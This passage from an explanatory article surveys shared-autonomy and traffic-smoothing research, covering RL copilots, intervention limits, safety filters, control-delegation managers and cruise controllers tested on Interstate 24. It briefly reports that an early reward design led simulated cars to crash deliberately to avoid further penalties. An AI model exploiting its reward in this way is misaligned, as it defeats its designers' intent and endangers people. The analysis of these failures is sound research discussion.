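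With this objective, the pilot decides where to go and can change destination in mid-flight. Sixteen people used the same copilot to land between the flags and to fly to a floating target, and it had no information about which task they were doing. They succeeded much more often than with a placebo copilot that did nothing, and landed successfully 90% of the time on average. They also rated the real copilot as more consistent than the placebo, perhaps because people judge consistency by whether the craft does what they hoped.

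The results were weaker in a drone simulator, where another 16 people tried to reach a target. Eleven of them crashed significantly less often with the copilot, but only seven reached the target significantly more often. Participants commonly said that the copilot steadied the drone by overriding their commands, and flights ran out of time more often. In tests with simulated pilots, one copilot cut a laggy pilot's crashes from 23% of flights to 1%, but also cut successes from 68% to 6%. Minimising the corrections did not prevent this. The copilot makes the smallest corrections that meet the designer's standard, but these may still be large if the standard favours slow, level flight.

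The choice of training pilot made a large difference here too. Training took 100 million time steps, too many for a person to take part in, so Schaff and Walter recorded nine people playing Lunar Lander and trained networks to imitate them, including beginners' errors. On their own, these imitators crashed in 99.6% of attempts. A copilot trained with them cut this to 1.5%, though it hardly ever got them to the landing site. A copilot trained with a laggy pilot only cut it to 98.8%. The laggy pilot, however, did best with a copilot that had trained with a noisy pilot. The noisy pilot's random errors may have exposed that copilot to a wider variety of problems.

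Schaff and Walter acknowledge that even imitators are limited, because they copy how people fly without help, and people fly differently once they have it.

### Limiting how often the agent intervenes

Frequent corrections may annoy a pilot even when each one is small. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) limited the number of interventions directly. In their budget method, the copilot may override the pilot only a fixed number of times in each run, and it receives the number remaining as an input. Once it has used them all, the pilot's command always stands. In their penalty method, the copilot loses a fixed number of points for every override. They also tried adjusting the penalty during training, raising it when overrides exceed a target rate and lowering it when they fall below.

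With a fixed penalty of 5 points, a well-trained copilot intervenes only when it expects to improve the return by more than 5. This avoids the α rule's problem with high stakes, because the threshold is an absolute loss. But the designer has to understand the scale of the rewards well enough to know what 5 points are worth.

Tan and colleagues tested the methods on simulated players of Lunar Lander and Super Mario Bros. The fixed penalty generally worked best, and came close to the best possible scores in Super Mario Bros. while overriding about a fifth of the player's actions. The budget method did very badly with the laggy pilot, whose runs lasted longer and so needed more overrides. The adjustable penalty was easier to set, since a designer could enter a target rate such as 10%. But the copilot exceeded the target whenever overriding increased the reward enough, so a user who wanted few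 interventions could still get many.

Only the budget guarantees a limit on the copilot's corrections, but in a car that limit could be dangerous, because a copilot that has used its last correction in slow traffic can't help when the lorry ahead brakes. Training encourages the copilot to save corrections for emergencies, but only for those about as frequent as the ones in training.

In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) question the aim of keeping interventions rare, arguing that only unnecessary ones are bad. They propose that a copilot should override the pilot only when its own action is better for every goal the pilot might have. If there are nine possible landing sites and drifting left is good for some of them, the copilot lets the pilot drift left, even if its best guess is that the pilot should go right. It intervenes if the pilot's command would flip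 the craft over, because that is bad for all nine.

To build this copilot, McMahan and colleagues first trained an expert agent that could see the goal. They recorded 10 million of its actions, deleted the goals from the records and trained a copilot to produce similar actions. The copilot uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators, which Takuma Yoneda and colleagues had introduced for copilots in 2023. It adds random noise to the pilot's command and then removes it in steps, using a network that has learned what expert commands look like. A little noise leaves the command almost unchanged, while more noise moves it closer to what an expert might do. Yoneda's method adds the same amount of noise to every command and always carries out the result, whereas McMahan's carries out the copilot's version only when it is better for every goal.

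Eight people played Lunar Lander alone and with both kinds of copilot, without knowing which they had.

| Condition | Landed at the goal | Landed elsewhere | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copilot | 14% | 0.2% | 86% | 0% |
| Copilot that adjusts every command | 68% | 14% | 4% | 14% |
| Copilot that intervenes only when better for every goal | 92% | 0% | 8% | 0.1% |

The players felt more in control with the selective copilot than with the constant one, and rated the effect of their own inputs about as highly as when they flew alone. However, the constant copilot had half the crash rate. The selective copilot is clearly better for a game, but the owner of an expensive drone might accept more timeouts to have fewer crashes.

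The copilot's implied objective is to prevent actions that would be mistakes whatever the person wanted. It therefore does not help a pilot who is flying smoothly towards the wrong site, and fewer actions are bad for every goal when it has more goals to consider. It also needs a list of goals, although a rough one may be enough. In a simulated robot arm task, the selective copilot raised a noisy pilot's score from 1.6 targets a minute to 3.3 when given the true range of goals, and to 2.9 when given invented ones.

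A less obvious weakness is that the action values come from the expert agent, so they estimate how well things will turn out if an expert takes over after the pilot's next command. A fast, steep approach may score well because an expert could recover from it, even though the beginner who is flying could not.

### Safety filters

A safety filter changes the person's commands only to prevent a defined failure, not to improve their performance. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built one for a realistic car racing simulator, where failure meant leaving the track or touching another car. They define a safety margin g as the distance to the edge of the track or to the nearest car, whichever is smaller. The margin becomes negative when the car has failed.

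The present margin is not enough to go on. A car may be 50 metres from the edge of the track and still be certain to leave it, because it is going too fast for the bend. The filter therefore uses a safety value, which is the smallest margin the car will have from now on if the controls do everything possible to keep it safe:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max V(f(x, u)) }

Here x is the present situation, u is a command, f(x, u) is the situation that follows, and the maximum runs over all possible commands. The formula takes the lower of the present margin and the smallest future margin under the safest driving. If V is negative, no driver could avoid failure. The filter also needs Q(x, u), the safety value if the car carries out command u now and drives as safely as possible afterwards.

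The action values in the motorway example add up rewards, so a long stretch of good driving can make up for one terrible second. The safety value records only the worst moment, so it stays low after a crash however good the rest of the driving is.

Engineers can calculate the safety value V exactly only for systems described by about six numbers, and this filter receives 133. Oh and colleagues therefore used deep reinforcement learning to approximate V and to train a fallback driver that always tries to maximise it. Training took more than three weeks. The simulator starts each run with the car standing still in the middle of the road, where the fallback driver can learn little about danger. The researchers therefore had other policies drive the car fast and then badly, and often began training at the point where the car was about to fail.

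A conventional filter, which they call a last-resort filter, works as a switch:

carry out the driver's command if V(x) > 0, and the fallback driver's command otherwise

With this approach, the driver has complete freedom until the last possible moment, when the fallback driver takes over entirely. The fallback driver does not account for what the person was trying to do, so the takeover can feel violent.

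Oh and colleagues' own filter starts earlier and does less:

carry out the command u closest to the driver's, subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γ V(x)

γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and they set it at 0.7. Suppose the safety value is now 10 metres, so the next value must be at least 7. If the driver's command would bring the value to 8, the filter leaves the command unchanged. If the command would bring it to 4, the filter looks for the nearest command that keeps it at 7 or more. The last-resort filter would have allowed the drop to 4, then intervened later and more forcefully. If the value keeps falling to the minimum, the next two minimums are 4.9 and about 3.4. The car can keep approaching the limit, but by less each time, and in theory it never crosses it.

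In tests where a trained policy stood in for the human driver, a higher γ made the ride smoother but changed more of the driver's input, leaving the driver with less control. Raising γ does not affect safety as long as the safety values are correct.

They are approximate because a network learned them. The filter was not safe enough when it searched all possible commands, so the researchers restricted the search to 2,000 commands on a straight line between the driver's command and the fallback driver's. The filter finds the safe command on that line closest to the driver's, but there may be a closer one elsewhere.

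### How drivers experienced the filters

Oh and colleagues tested both filters on 83 people, who drove a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit with a real steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove unassisted for five minutes, then completed a ten-minute middle session, then drove unassisted for another five minutes. In the middle session, 29 people drove with the smoother filter, 29 with the last-resort filter, and 25 with no assistance. The researchers told everyone that they might receive AI assistance in that session, which helps separate the filters' effects from the effect of expecting help. Arrows on the screen showed when a filter was changing a command and by how much.

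Drivers with the smoother filter had almost no failures. They left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers and had significantly fewer failures overall. They also did better than drivers with the last-resort filter, but this difference could have been due to chance, as could the differences in collisions with the other car. The researchers had not trained the filter against opponents that might do anything, because an opponent can always swerve into the car beside it, and a filter that guarded against this would never permit overtaking.

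The filters differed most clearly in how they felt to drive with. Drivers with the smoother filter reported a significantly stronger sense of control and a significantly smoother drive. Drivers with the last-resort filter felt less in control than they had in their own unassisted first session. Unassisted drivers felt most in control but were less satisfied than those with the smoother filter.

Drivers felt more in control with the smoother filter even though it intervened more often, for 30% of the session against 20% for the other filter. Its changes were smaller, averaging 0.18 on the study's scale against 0.31. The result suggests that methods that count interventions are using a poor measure of what people dislike about them. The filters also differed in timing and smoothness, so the study doesn't show which of the three differences mattered most.

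Oh and colleagues also conclude that their filter does not reduce the sense of control compared with no filter, which is harder to accept. They found no significant difference, but with fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of control. Drivers may also have come to rely on the filters. In the last session, when no one had help, both assisted groups became slower while the unassisted group kept improving, though these differences were not significant either.

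A safety filter's objective is to obey the person unless doing so would lead to a listed failure. This objective is easy to explain and check, but the filter guards only against the failures on the list. A filter that protects the edge of the track and the other cars won't protect pedestrians unless someone adds them to the margin. It also won't help a driver who is slow, lost or wasting fuel, and isn't meant to. Highway cruise controllers often use a simpler version with fixed limits, such as a minimum distance to the car in front.

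### Giving the whole task to one party

Sometimes a compromise between two good commands is worse than either. If the driver wants to pass an obstacle on the left and the agent wants to pass it on the right, averaging their steering commands sends the car straight into it. One way to avoid this is to give full control to one party at a time and let software decide which.

The simplest way to decide who has control is to compare action values. Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, train an agent alongside an existing controller, which could be a conventional program or a person. At each step, the agent estimates the value of its own action and of the controller's, and takes control only if its own is higher. In their test, the existing controller headed straight for a goal and got stuck behind any obstacle in the way. In an example run, the agent steered around the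 obstacle and then handed back control for the rest of the journey.

This makes good use of the different strengths of the person and the agent, but the agent is judging its own actions. If it overrates them in an unfamiliar situation, it will take control when it shouldn't. A manager separate from both avoids some of this bias. Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023), in *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, trained such a manager to assign a simulated car to a human driver or an autonomous one. Its network receives a picture of what each driver can see and information such as the weather and the light. It can learn, for example, to choose the autonomous driver in fog if that driver's sensors still work.

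The manager receives a single reward at the end of each run:

reward = 100 − steps − reversals if the car reaches its goal

reward = −100 − steps − reversals otherwise

A reversal means changing drivers and then immediately changing back. When the manager chose the driver, the car arrived without a collision whenever at least one driver could complete the run safely. A manager that chose at random had as many as 26 avoidable collisions in one test. Both drivers were simulated, though, and differed only in what they could see. They followed fixed routes and controlled only their speed.

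The penalty for reversals did not always work. In one set of runs at a T-junction, fog impaired both drivers, and the autonomous one also had trouble detecting cars of a certain colour. When at least one driver could complete the run safely, the manager switched drivers an average of 21 to 31 times per run, depending on the case, and many of the switches were reversals. It switched most when either driver could have managed alone. The penalty for a reversal is only one point, the same as for one extra time step, so it did little to discourage them.

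A more serious flaw in the formula, which did not show up in these short runs, is that a manager trained with this reward could learn to favor crashing on long trips. At the T-junction, a safe run lasted about 165 steps and scored about −65, while a crash typically came after about 85 steps and scored about −185. A safe run of 300 steps would score −200, which is worse than the early crash.

A year later, the same researchers used a better formula in *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024). The manager intervenes only when the team breaks a constraint, for example by coming too close to a dangerous square on a grid. It then chooses who should act next. Its reward is 1 − tanh(νρ) if the team reaches its goal and −tanh(νρ) if it doesn't, where ρ is the number of times the manager intervened and ν sets how much that number matters. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 without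 reaching it, so success always scores higher than failure, however often the manager intervenes. In the grid tests, most of the manager's scores were perfect or nearly so, but the teams again consisted of simulated agents. The manager also depends on a well-chosen constraint, since one that triggers too late leaves the team no time to recover.

These managers optimise the team's result, and in the driving study Fuchs and colleagues explicitly give no preference to the human driver. Someone who enjoys driving, or wants to stay in practice, would have to give it up whenever the manager rated the autonomous driver slightly better. The researchers also assume that both drivers stay alert and can take control as soon as the manager chooses them. This is reasonable for software, but a person who has not been steering for twenty minutes may need several seconds to work out what is happening, and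 a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres in three seconds.

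## Controllers trained on the assumption that drivers do not adapt

The simulated people used in training usually follow a fixed rule, like the always-alert drivers in Fuchs and colleagues' studies. Researchers have also used this approach to train cruise controllers that smooth traffic, and have tested them on a public highway with 100 cars.

### The person as part of the environment

When a person and an agent both act, what happens next depends on both of them. Let s be the situation, u the person's action and a the agent's action, and let P(s′ | s, u, a) be the probability that situation s′ follows. If the person chooses u by a fixed policy π(u | s, a), the agent can average over everything the person might do:

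P_π(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(u | s, a) × P(s′ | s, u, a)

where the sum runs over the person's possible actions. The left-hand side contains only the agent's action. A problem with two decision-makers has become a problem with one, and the person is now part of the environment, along with the hills and the weather.

Suppose that when an agent eases off in heavy traffic, the driver behind brakes 80% of the time and changes lanes 20% of the time. The agent only needs to learn that easing off leads to a slower car behind in 80% of cases and an empty space behind in the rest. It can learn this without knowing what the driver wants.

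A non-learning user is a person whose policy π stays the same throughout training and use. Such a person can still react to the agent, for example by braking when it brakes or by following its advice after a delay, and can make random mistakes, but experience with the agent never changes how they react. Suppose the agent learns its action values while the driver behind changes lanes 20% of the time. If its easing off annoys that driver so much that after a month they change lanes 60% of the time, those values are out of date.

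Designers accept the assumption mainly because it makes training manageable. If the driver never adapts, the same action in the same situation always has the same chance of each result, and ordinary reinforcement learning relies on this to converge on action values. To simulate a driver who learns, a designer would have to specify how drivers learn, and there is little evidence about that before a controller is on the road. The assumption is also fairly plausible for other drivers in traffic, who may spend a minute behind a controlled car without knowing it is controlled, but much less so for the car's owner, who uses the controller every day.

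Drivers can adapt to a controller even if they took no part in training it. Someone who buys the car next year, after training has ended, may change how they drive within a week. Drivers can also contribute to training without adapting, for example by driving a car that records how people brake before the controller exists. Since real drivers do change their behaviour once a controller is driving, designers can't infer that users will stay the same just because they were absent from training.

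### A formula that stands in for drivers

In heavy traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next brakes slightly more, and cars further back come to a halt. The halt then travels backwards along the road as a stop-and-go wave. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 22 cars drove around a 230-metre ring and small variations in speed grew into a wave without any obstacle to cause it.

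*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the experiment, in which one controlled car calmed the waves produced by 21 human drivers. The drivers were told to close the gap to the car in front while driving safely, and did not know the purpose of the experiment. Such instructions make people behave more like users who do not learn than they would on their own commute.

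Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to do the same job on a highway. Their simulated drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula widely used in traffic research. It gives a driver's acceleration from the driver's speed v, the gap s to the car in front, and the speed Δv at which the driver is approaching that car.

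acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + v Δv / (2√(ab))

Here s\* is the gap the driver wants. If the terms after s₀ add up to less than zero, the model sets their sum to zero. The driver accelerates on an open road, eases off when approaching the preferred speed v₀, and brakes when the gap is too small. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) gives the values for this family of controllers: a preferred speed of 35 metres per second, a minimum gap s₀ of 2 metres, a time gap T of 1.24 seconds, and a maximum acceleration a of 1.3 and a comfortable braking rate b of 2 metres per second squared.

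A simulated driver is travelling at 15 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car at the same speed. The driver's target gap is 20.6 metres, less than the actual gap, and the driver accelerates at 0.64 metres per second squared. If the car in front is 3 metres per second slower, the target gap grows to about 34.6 metres, and the driver brakes at 0.47 metres per second squared.

The modelled driver has no memory, so it responds the same way the thousandth time the car in front leaves a long gap as it did the first. It never becomes impatient or learns to rely on the smoother traffic. Lichtlé and colleagues also chose the model's parameters so that traffic waves grow at speeds below 18 metres per second, as they do among real drivers.

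### One controlled car and 24 followers

The simulated road has a single lane. The car at the front replays a recording of a real drive on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, so it can't react to anything. The controlled car comes next, followed by 24 cars driven by the formula. Researchers still use this kind of set-up. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), for example, puts a trained car behind a leader that follows recorded driving data.

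The agent receives its own speed, the speed of the car in front, the gap between them, and target speeds for its current position and for points up to a kilometre ahead. A separate program calculates the target speeds from traffic data about three minutes old. The agent outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 metres per second squared. Lichtlé and colleagues trained it on 50-second pieces of four recorded drives that contained waves. Even if the simulated drivers could form habits, 50 seconds would be too short for the agent to learn about them.

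The reward function has four terms, all of them penalties:

reward = −0.06 × fuel − 0.02 × acceleration² − 0.6 × (1 if the gap is outside its limits, otherwise 0) − 0.005 × gap/speed

| Term | Coefficient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Average fuel use of all 25 cars | 0.06 | Save fuel across the traffic |
| Square of the controlled car's acceleration | 0.02 | Keep the occupants comfortable, and save fuel indirectly |
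| Gap outside its limits | 0.6 | Stop the agent from relying on the forced braking and acceleration described below |
| Gap divided by speed, in seconds | 0.005 | Discourage needlessly long gaps |

The last term applies only when the gap is more than 10 metres and the car is moving faster than 1 metre per second. The penalty for a three-second gap is 0.015 points per step, slightly less than the penalty for accelerating at 1 metre per second squared. The penalty for leaving the permitted range is 0.6, more than three times the comfort penalty for the hardest braking the agent can choose.

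Two fixed rules can override the agent. If the gap becomes too short, the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared whatever the agent prefers. The lower limit is

6 × (1.133 × own speed + 1 − speed of the car in front)

which comes to 30 metres when both cars are doing 30 metres per second. If the car in front slows to 25, the limit doubles to 60 metres. The other rule makes the car accelerate at 1.5 if the gap exceeds 120 metres or six seconds of travel, whichever is longer. This upper limit prevents an absurd solution, since the surest way to save fuel is to stop.

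Lichtlé and colleagues tested the finished agent on six other recorded drives, with 200 simulated cars behind the leader. The table shows how much the miles per gallon of all 200 cars rose on three of these drives, compared with when the formula drove every car.

| Recorded drive | 10% of cars controlled | 4% controlled | 4% controlled, with lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 1, mostly free-flowing | +7.3% | +4.3% | +6.1% |
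| Drive 5 | +22.6% | +17.1% | +8.4% |
| Drive 6, many stop-and-go waves | +29.0% | +20.0% | +15.4% |

A car that goes 15.4% further on each gallon uses 13.3% less fuel for the same distance, though the researchers describe the 15.4% as a cut of over 15% in energy use. This is still a large saving from controlling one car in 25. Throughput, the number of cars that get through in a given time, fell by 5% because the agent smooths waves by keeping longer gaps.

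The driver model affects these figures twice, because it simulates both the followers and the traffic used for comparison. The designers set it to produce waves, and the agent saves fuel by removing them. If real drivers produced weaker waves, the agent would have less fuel to save. In the lane-changing column, letting simulated drivers move into the gaps halved the gain on drive 5, which suggests how much other drivers' responses can matter.

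### How the reward came to include other people's fuel

Jang and colleagues report that the designers first penalized the agent for its own fuel use and acceleration, before switching to the fuel use of 25 cars. With the first version, the simulated cars left very large gaps, and they crashed because crashing avoided further penalties. The same flaw could affect Fuchs and colleagues' manager on long trips.

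The next version gave the agent a point for every time step and penalised it for triggering the gap limits. The crashes continued, and most of the controllers made fuel economy worse. Some saved fuel for the controlled car but not for the traffic as a whole.

In the third version, the designers replaced the agent's own fuel use with the average for the controlled car and its 24 followers. They also made the agent take account of rewards further in the future. The crashes stopped, and miles per gallon rose by 20% for the traffic and 27% for the controlled car. We can't tell how much of this came from each change. The agent still kept the longest gap it could, so the designers added a small penalty for the gap in a fourth version.

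In these results, the occupant's car saved fuel when the agent's reward also included other cars' fuel use, so a reward that covers only the occupant does not necessarily serve the occupant best. The wider reward may have been easier to learn from because it measured whether the agent was removing waves.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 the CIRCLES Consortium, a group of universities and companies, tested a later version on Interstate 24. The agent adjusted two settings of the Nissan Rogue's built-in adaptive cruise control, the maximum speed and the gap (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds), because setting the acceleration directly would have limited the test to a few cars. Nissan's system did the following and kept its standard safety functions. The agent no longer received the distance to the car in front, only whether there was one within about 80 metres.

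Its reward still included the average fuel use of 25 cars. It also penalised acceleration, gaps outside the limits, and the difference between the car's speed and the target speed from the traffic program.

A person sat at the wheel throughout. Of the 702 people who answered the recruitment notice, 170 attended the training. Ameli and colleagues list the drivers' instructions in order of priority: stay safe, follow the route, turn on the cruise control when it is safe, and keep to the assigned lane. The drivers looped the same stretch during the morning rush hour and took breaks to stay alert. *I-24 Traffic Experiment Utilizes Technology to Study Traffic Jams*, in the trade publication Roads & Bridges, reports a total of 150 drivers and 2,500 hours at the wheel.

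Friday was the only day of the week when all 100 cars ran the trained agent without a reported fault. On Monday more than 80 cars ran Nissan's ordinary cruise control, and on Tuesday bad weather kept the main fleet off the road. More than 80 cars ran the agent on Wednesday and Thursday, but on Thursday the server that supplied target speeds responded slowly or not at all.

A system of 276 overhead cameras recorded about 600,000 vehicle paths each morning along 4.2 miles of the highway. Traffic varies so much from day to day that Jang and colleagues could not say what it would have been like without the controlled cars, so they compared vehicles close behind a controlled car with vehicles further back. The closer vehicles varied less in speed and, according to a formula based on vehicle type, speed, acceleration and slope, burned fuel at a lower rate. In slow traffic on Friday, a measure of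 the spread of speeds and accelerations was 10.2 within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 metres.

This evidence is encouraging but fairly weak. Vehicles close behind a controlled car were also slower on average, and a slower car tends to burn less fuel per second even if it burns no less per mile. The controlled cars may also have been in places where traffic was already steadier. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the fuel savings of about 9% they quote for the deployed design come from simulation.

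During the same week, Hayat and colleagues ran a single car with a hand-designed controller that used no reinforcement learning. Speed variance over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car was half that in front, although waves began to reappear about 600 metres back. Comparing traffic ahead of and behind the same car at the same time avoids differences between days, but this was one car on one morning. The result suggests that a controller can smooth traffic without being trained, so the choice of objective may matter more here than the training method.

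### The people in and around the cars

Much less is known about how the test felt to the people involved, but feedback from drivers did change the design. After test drives, the team stopped the agent from choosing a speed setting more than 15 mph (about 7 metres per second) below the car's recent average speed or more than 5 mph above it, to make the ride smoother. Engineers thus addressed drivers' comfort partly by adding a limit after training, and the network was never trained on the drivers' complaints.

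*Medium-scale to large-scale implementation of cyber-physical human experiments in live traffic* (McQuade, Denaro and colleagues, 2022) describes a smaller test, in August 2021, that gives some idea of how often people intervened. Four controlled cars drove in a line with seven ordinary ones. The controlled cars kept a gap of about three seconds, while the ordinary cars kept shorter and much more erratic gaps. The researchers had told the drivers of the controlled cars to disengage the agent whenever conditions became unsafe, and each did so a handful of times in the drive the paper examines.

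Those four drivers were PhD students who had worked on the control algorithms, so they knew why the car was hanging back and presumably wanted it to succeed. The drivers in 2022 were a broader group, but they were also there to run an experiment and weren't trying to get anywhere. A commuter who is late for work might be far less patient with a three-second gap that other cars keep filling.

The other drivers on the highway took part without choosing to, and their cars produced about 99% of the recorded data points. The cameras could show whether these drivers slowed down or changed lanes, but not whether they minded.

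### Advice that a driver only partly follows

An agent can also try to smooth traffic by telling a driver what speed to hold. The driver keeps full control of the car, so the agent's success depends on whether the driver complies. Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation*, using a simulated single-lane ring with 40 cars, one of which received advice.

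They built on an earlier agent whose only reward was the speed of the advised car. This reward taught the agent to recommend tailgating unless the designer capped the advised speed close to the best speed for that road. On a single-lane ring, a car can go faster than the others only by closing up on the car in front. The agent will therefore use up the gap, and the car must then brake whenever the one in front does.

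The new reward increases with the average speed of all 40 cars and penalises the average distance between cars and large changes in advice. Hasan and colleagues credit the distance penalty with preventing tailgating. But on a closed ring the 40 gaps always add up to the same total, so the average gap and the penalty can't change. If the new reward discourages tailgating, it probably does so by including every car's speed. Hasan and colleagues also suggest penalising only the gaps directly in front of and behind the advised car, which would avoid this problem.

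The earlier agent already held each piece of advice constant for a few seconds, because people need time to notice a new number and change speed. Hasan and colleagues tried 5, 7 and 10 seconds. They also added a model of compliance:

speed driven = speed advised σ seconds ago + m + k

The delay σ is between 2 and 6 seconds. The offset m, between −7.5 and +7.5 metres per second, is how much slower or faster than the advice a driver deliberately goes. The random error k represents the difficulty of holding an exact speed. If the advice is 8 metres per second, a driver with a four-second delay and an offset of −2.5 metres per second will, after four seconds, be driving at about 5.5 metres per second.

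This driver disobeys but does not learn, whereas the agent can adjust to the driver. In one simulated run, the driver always went 2.5 metres per second too slowly, and the agent responded by advising a higher speed. A real driver might notice after a few days that the advice was inflated and subtract more, and the agent would then have to inflate it further. The model rules this out by keeping m constant.

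Sixteen people, with an average age of 23, then tried the advice in a driving simulator. Each drove nine trials of up to five minutes, covering three agents and three holding times. One agent also received an estimate of the driver's habits, which another network inferred from the driver's recent driving. The table shows the average speed in metres per second.

| Advice held for | Agent rewarded for own speed only | Agent with new reward and driver model | The same, personalised |
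|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 6.3 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| 7 seconds | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| 10 seconds | 5.0 | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Drivers went faster with the new agents at every holding time, but personalising the advice helped only at 10 seconds. Because the researchers changed the reward and the driver model together, the study can't show which change mattered more. Every trial involved advice, so the study also doesn't show how much better advice is than none.

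Participants preferred advice that changed less often. Those using the new agent without personalisation rated its usability at 48 out of 100 with a 5-second hold and 72.5 with a 10-second hold. They disliked jumps of more than about 10 mph, and said they would rather hear "speed up" or "slow down" than an exact figure. One, following slow advice from the older agent with open road ahead, said, "I feel like I was the one who was making this congestion". Another drove faster than advised because the advice seemed too slow.

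Hasan and colleagues also found that real driving differed from the Intelligent Driver Model. People sped up steadily and braked abruptly, while the simulated cars moved in regular waves. The new agents still performed well, which suggests that training with varied delays and offsets makes them somewhat less sensitive to errors in the driver model. A five-minute trial can't show whether this benefit would last once drivers had formed an opinion of the advice.

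### Speed limits that an agent sets

A road operator can influence every driver at once through variable speed limits, shown on electronic signs above the road. Near Nashville, researchers have put agents trained by reinforcement learning in charge of such signs on 67 gantries, along 17 miles of Interstate 24 in each direction. Earlier agents had set limits only in simulation, where drivers, vehicles and weather vary less than on a real highway.

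The agents' users are everyone on the road, and none of them handed over control. Drivers can't switch the agent off, but they can ignore it, and Hasan and colleagues note that drivers often deliberately disregard speed limits. Designers who train such agents therefore need a model of compliance as much as designers of dashboard displays do. If simulated drivers obey every sign, lowering the limit will have less effect on the road than it did in training. Drivers may also come to trust the signs less if the limit often drops to 40 mph for a wave that dissolves before they arrive, and a model with fixed compliance would not capture that change.

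### Whose objective counts

The occupant of a controlled car may want to arrive soon and travel comfortably. Other drivers want much the same, while the road's operator cares about safety and how many vehicles get through. A reward function sets the relative weight of these interests, even if its designer never thinks of it that way.

In Lichtlé and colleagues' formula, the occupant's fuel makes up only 1/25 of the fuel term. The formula therefore favors burning 10 extra units of the occupant's petrol if that saves each of the 24 followers 1 unit. The comfort term covers only the controlled car, and there is no term for travel time. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes damping waves as building "altruism" into the control objective. "Altruism" is an odd word for this, because the designer makes the decision and the occupant may never find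 out. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the objective trades some direct alignment for social alignment.

How much the interests conflict depends on the traffic. Jang and colleagues simulated three traffic conditions in which a network trained for low speeds controlled 4% of cars.

| Traffic | Miles per gallon, without and with control | Average speed in mph, without and with control |
|---|---|---|
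| Bottleneck | 33.6, 36.0 | 11.6, 12.7 |
| Travelling wave | 37.9, 46.5 | 40.1, 39.5 |
| Free-flowing | 36.9, 49.2 | 71.9, 52.1 |

In the bottleneck, traffic used less fuel and moved faster. In the travelling wave, it used much less fuel and moved only very slightly slower. In free-flowing traffic, the network saved fuel by slowing everyone down by 20 mph. Over ten miles, each driver would save about a quarter of a litre of petrol and arrive about three minutes later.

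Some drivers would accept that trade-off, but many would not. Jang and colleagues decided for them by using a different network above 60 mph, which kept traffic at about 72 mph and saved no fuel. This seems sensible, but it is a judgement about how much people's time is worth.

The 5% loss of throughput in Lichtlé and colleagues' simulation would also affect people outside the group of 25 cars. If fewer vehicles get through each hour, some of the delay falls on drivers still waiting to join the highway. The reward function does not count them, although a road operator would probably care about them. Lichtlé and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and suggest adjusting it by changing the share of controlled cars. Allowing shorter gaps would also help throughput but reduce the fuel savings.

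In a privately owned car, the occupant's interests also need some weight because a driver who is tired of watching other cars fill the gap can turn the controller off, which ends its fuel savings for everyone. The simulated occupant never turned it off, so the agent could not learn how much delay a real driver would tolerate.

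## What people do once a controller is driving

Real drivers change their habits within weeks, unlike the simulated drivers in traffic-smoothing research, and people who use coding agents change theirs too. Many of them watch less closely as they gain experience, but it is much less clear how much harm this does.

### Why automation makes the remaining work harder

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this might happen. The paper was mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where designers automated what they could and left operators the tasks they couldn't think how to automate. Often this meant watching for faults and taking over when one occurred. Operators who take over need more skill than usual, because something has probably gone wrong, but they have had less practice than people who run the plant by hand.

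An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. They may also be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or their own last adjustment was wrong. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this.

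Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a car that steers against the pull of a soft tyre may give its driver no sign of trouble until it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

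The argument applies only partly to cars. When the agent controls only the speed, the driver still steers and so keeps some practice and awareness of the road. In the racing study, participants showed no statistically significant loss of skill after using a safety filter.

### Which of these systems use reinforcement learning

The cruise controller in the Interstate 24 test was trained with reinforcement learning, which developers also use, along with other methods, to train the models behind coding agents. There is no public evidence that the Volvo, Tesla, Nissan, BMW and Ford systems in the driver studies and crash reports below were trained this way. Tesla has not published a full account of how it trains its more capable system, Full Self-Driving. Researchers at Waymo described a way to combine reinforcement learning with imitation of human drivers in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022),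 but the paper doesn't establish that Waymo's cars use it on the road.

The driver studies are still relevant because drivers respond to what a car does and rarely know how engineers trained it. Drivers have little reason to keep watching a system that handles nearly everything, however it was trained. The exact figures may not apply to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, since it may make different mistakes.

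### Attention over a month of driving

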